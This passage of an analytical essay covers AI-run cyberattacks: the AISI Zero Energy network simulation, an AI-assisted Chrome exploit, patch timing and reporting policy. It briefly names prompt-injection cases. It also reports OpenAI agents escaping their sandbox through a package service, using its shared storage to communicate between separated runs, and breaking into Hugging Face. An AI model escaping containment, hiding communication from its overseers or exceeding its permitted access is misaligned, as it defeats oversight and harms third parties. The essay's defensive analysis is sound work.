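Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Given twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level, and the figure applies only to this network.

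The result at first seems to favour the engineering side, because careful people applied known precautions and the models still compromised the network. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and Windows internals. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

But AISI's simulated network lacked several known precautions. AISI set up a router wrongly, so the models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. It turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Nobody was watching for intruders, and a 15-hour attack gives a security team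 some time to notice it.

Other differences from real life could make the results overstate or understate the risk. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public versions might refuse to help. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no internet connection, cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Real users and old machines usually give an attacker more to exploit, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. AISI also thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results, but it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

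*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. If that holds in practice, a watchful security team could still stop attacks like those on Zero Energy. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the test gives no evidence that a model could evade such a team.

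The most useful follow-up would restore the missing precautions one at a time. If correcting the router stopped the models, the result would mainly show the need for careful configuration. If they still succeeded with every precaution in place and a team monitoring the network, defenders would need new methods. AISI plans to do part of this in its next version, which will isolate the network better and test starting positions both outside and inside it.

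### Whether AI-run attacks change the answer

AI-run attacks also occur outside tests. Tom's Hardware links China to an August attack on Taiwan's government, which it describes as the first that AI carried out from start to finish. It doesn't say how the attackers got in, so the case doesn't show whether they exploited an unknown flaw or a known one left open.

More is known about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct connections to the internet but let them fetch software packages through a shared service. The agents got that service to make outside requests for them, and used its shared storage to communicate between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. The paper attributes this to incomplete mediation, excessive privilege and an uncontrolled flow of information. These are all familiar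 failures, but to notice them in advance, someone would have had to think of a package service as a way out.

AI's clearest effect is on timing. Suppose a company installs updates once a month, and an attacker starts work the day a fix is published, because the fix shows where the flaw is. At Pedhapati's unaided pace of two to three months, the attacker finishes after the company has installed the fix. An attacker who uses AI and finishes in three days may have 27 days to exploit the flaw. Updating monthly was tolerable for years, but it becomes dangerous when attackers work this fast.

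Outdated components already leave known flaws open to attackers. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes how Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, used Claude Opus to help attack an old copy of the Chromium browser bundled inside the chat program Discord. The work took about a week, including some 20 hours of his guidance, and cost around $2,283. Discord's users had no easy way to know that the program contained an old browser.

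Haigh advises patching flaws within hours instead of days, taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks unaided, though he doesn't regard Zero Energy as proof that they can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He acknowledges that only the urgency of his advice is new. New Zealand's official guidance, NCSC NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), likewise says that effective security controls remain the best defence against flaws that AI discovers.

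Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a developer's safeguards, to match Astra's cyber abilities in 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that such models trail the leading ones by four to six months. AISI cautioned that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability, so the date is uncertain.

Defenders can use the same models. Twelve attempts to break into a network cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, and a company can run them before an attacker does, using its source code and network plans. The British government says two pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws across its systems. Someone still has to fix the flaws, so finding them faster does little for an organisation that already has a long list of unrepaired ones.

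This weakens the distinction between known and unknown flaws. If a flaw can be found for a few hundred dollars, a company that never looked for it has little excuse for not knowing about it. AI-run attacks therefore strengthen the case for ordinary care wherever a fix exists. They also strengthen the case for researching designs that remove whole classes of flaws, because defenders who repair bugs one by one now face attackers who can find them faster.

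### Research, ordinary care and outside pressure

New research is needed most where an agent has to act on what strangers write. No patch would have let Operator reliably distinguish genuine steps in a task from planted ones, and EchoLeak began with a well-written email that Copilot's classifier couldn't recognise as an attack.

Ordinary care would have prevented the problems with the forged click in Claude for Chrome, the branch names in Codex, Amp's editable settings and OpenAI's tokens, which had too many permissions. In Zero Energy, it would also have corrected the mistake specialists made with the router in a network designed to be secure.

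The case for outside pressure on suppliers is strongest for components that customers can't inspect, such as the old image library in Discourse and the old browser in Discord. The supplier can update these components but may bear little of the loss when an attacker breaks into a customer's systems. A rule that gave suppliers a deadline to replace components that have known flaws would address this without requiring a new defence.

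Rewards for finding flaws are another possible target. Working unaided, Pedhapati would have earned roughly $2,200 to $3,250 a month from OpenAI's $6,500 reward, and a criminal or a state might offer far more for access to the company's private code. Hacktron had other reasons to report the flaws, and AI has reduced the time it takes to find flaws to report. But a company that relies on outsiders' goodwill can't be sure that the next person who gets in will report the flaws too.

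### The records that would settle the rest

Published cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. Researchers prefer to write about new tricks, and bounty programmes usually pay only for flaws the company doesn't already know about, so the public record probably exaggerates the share of new flaws. Criminals have no reason to publish, and they often do well with old ones. A useful record of each break-in would include:

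- whether the flaw was already public, and how long a fix had been available;
- which precaution would have stopped the attack, and what it would have cost in lost work or features;
- why the precaution was missing, for example because of a mistake, a supplier's delay or a deliberate choice;
- how long the attacker had access, and who noticed.

The third item is the hardest to collect, because an honest answer can expose a company to a lawsuit. Investigators might have to promise confidentiality or publish only totals.

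Independent investigators could get a useful estimate from 100 break-ins chosen at random, rather than thousands. If they found that a cheap, known precaution would have stopped 80 of them, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. That finding would be a strong argument for deadlines, inspections and liability. If the number were 20, most of the money should go to research. The sample would be limited to break-ins that were detected and reported, which may differ from the rest.

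Britain doesn't yet have a reporting duty that would produce such records for AI. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the government is considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objects that the duty might apply only to victims that run essential services, not to AI companies. Victims' reports would leave out much of the explanation. Hugging Face could describe how the agents got into its systems, but only OpenAI could explain why the agents had a way out of OpenAI's systems.
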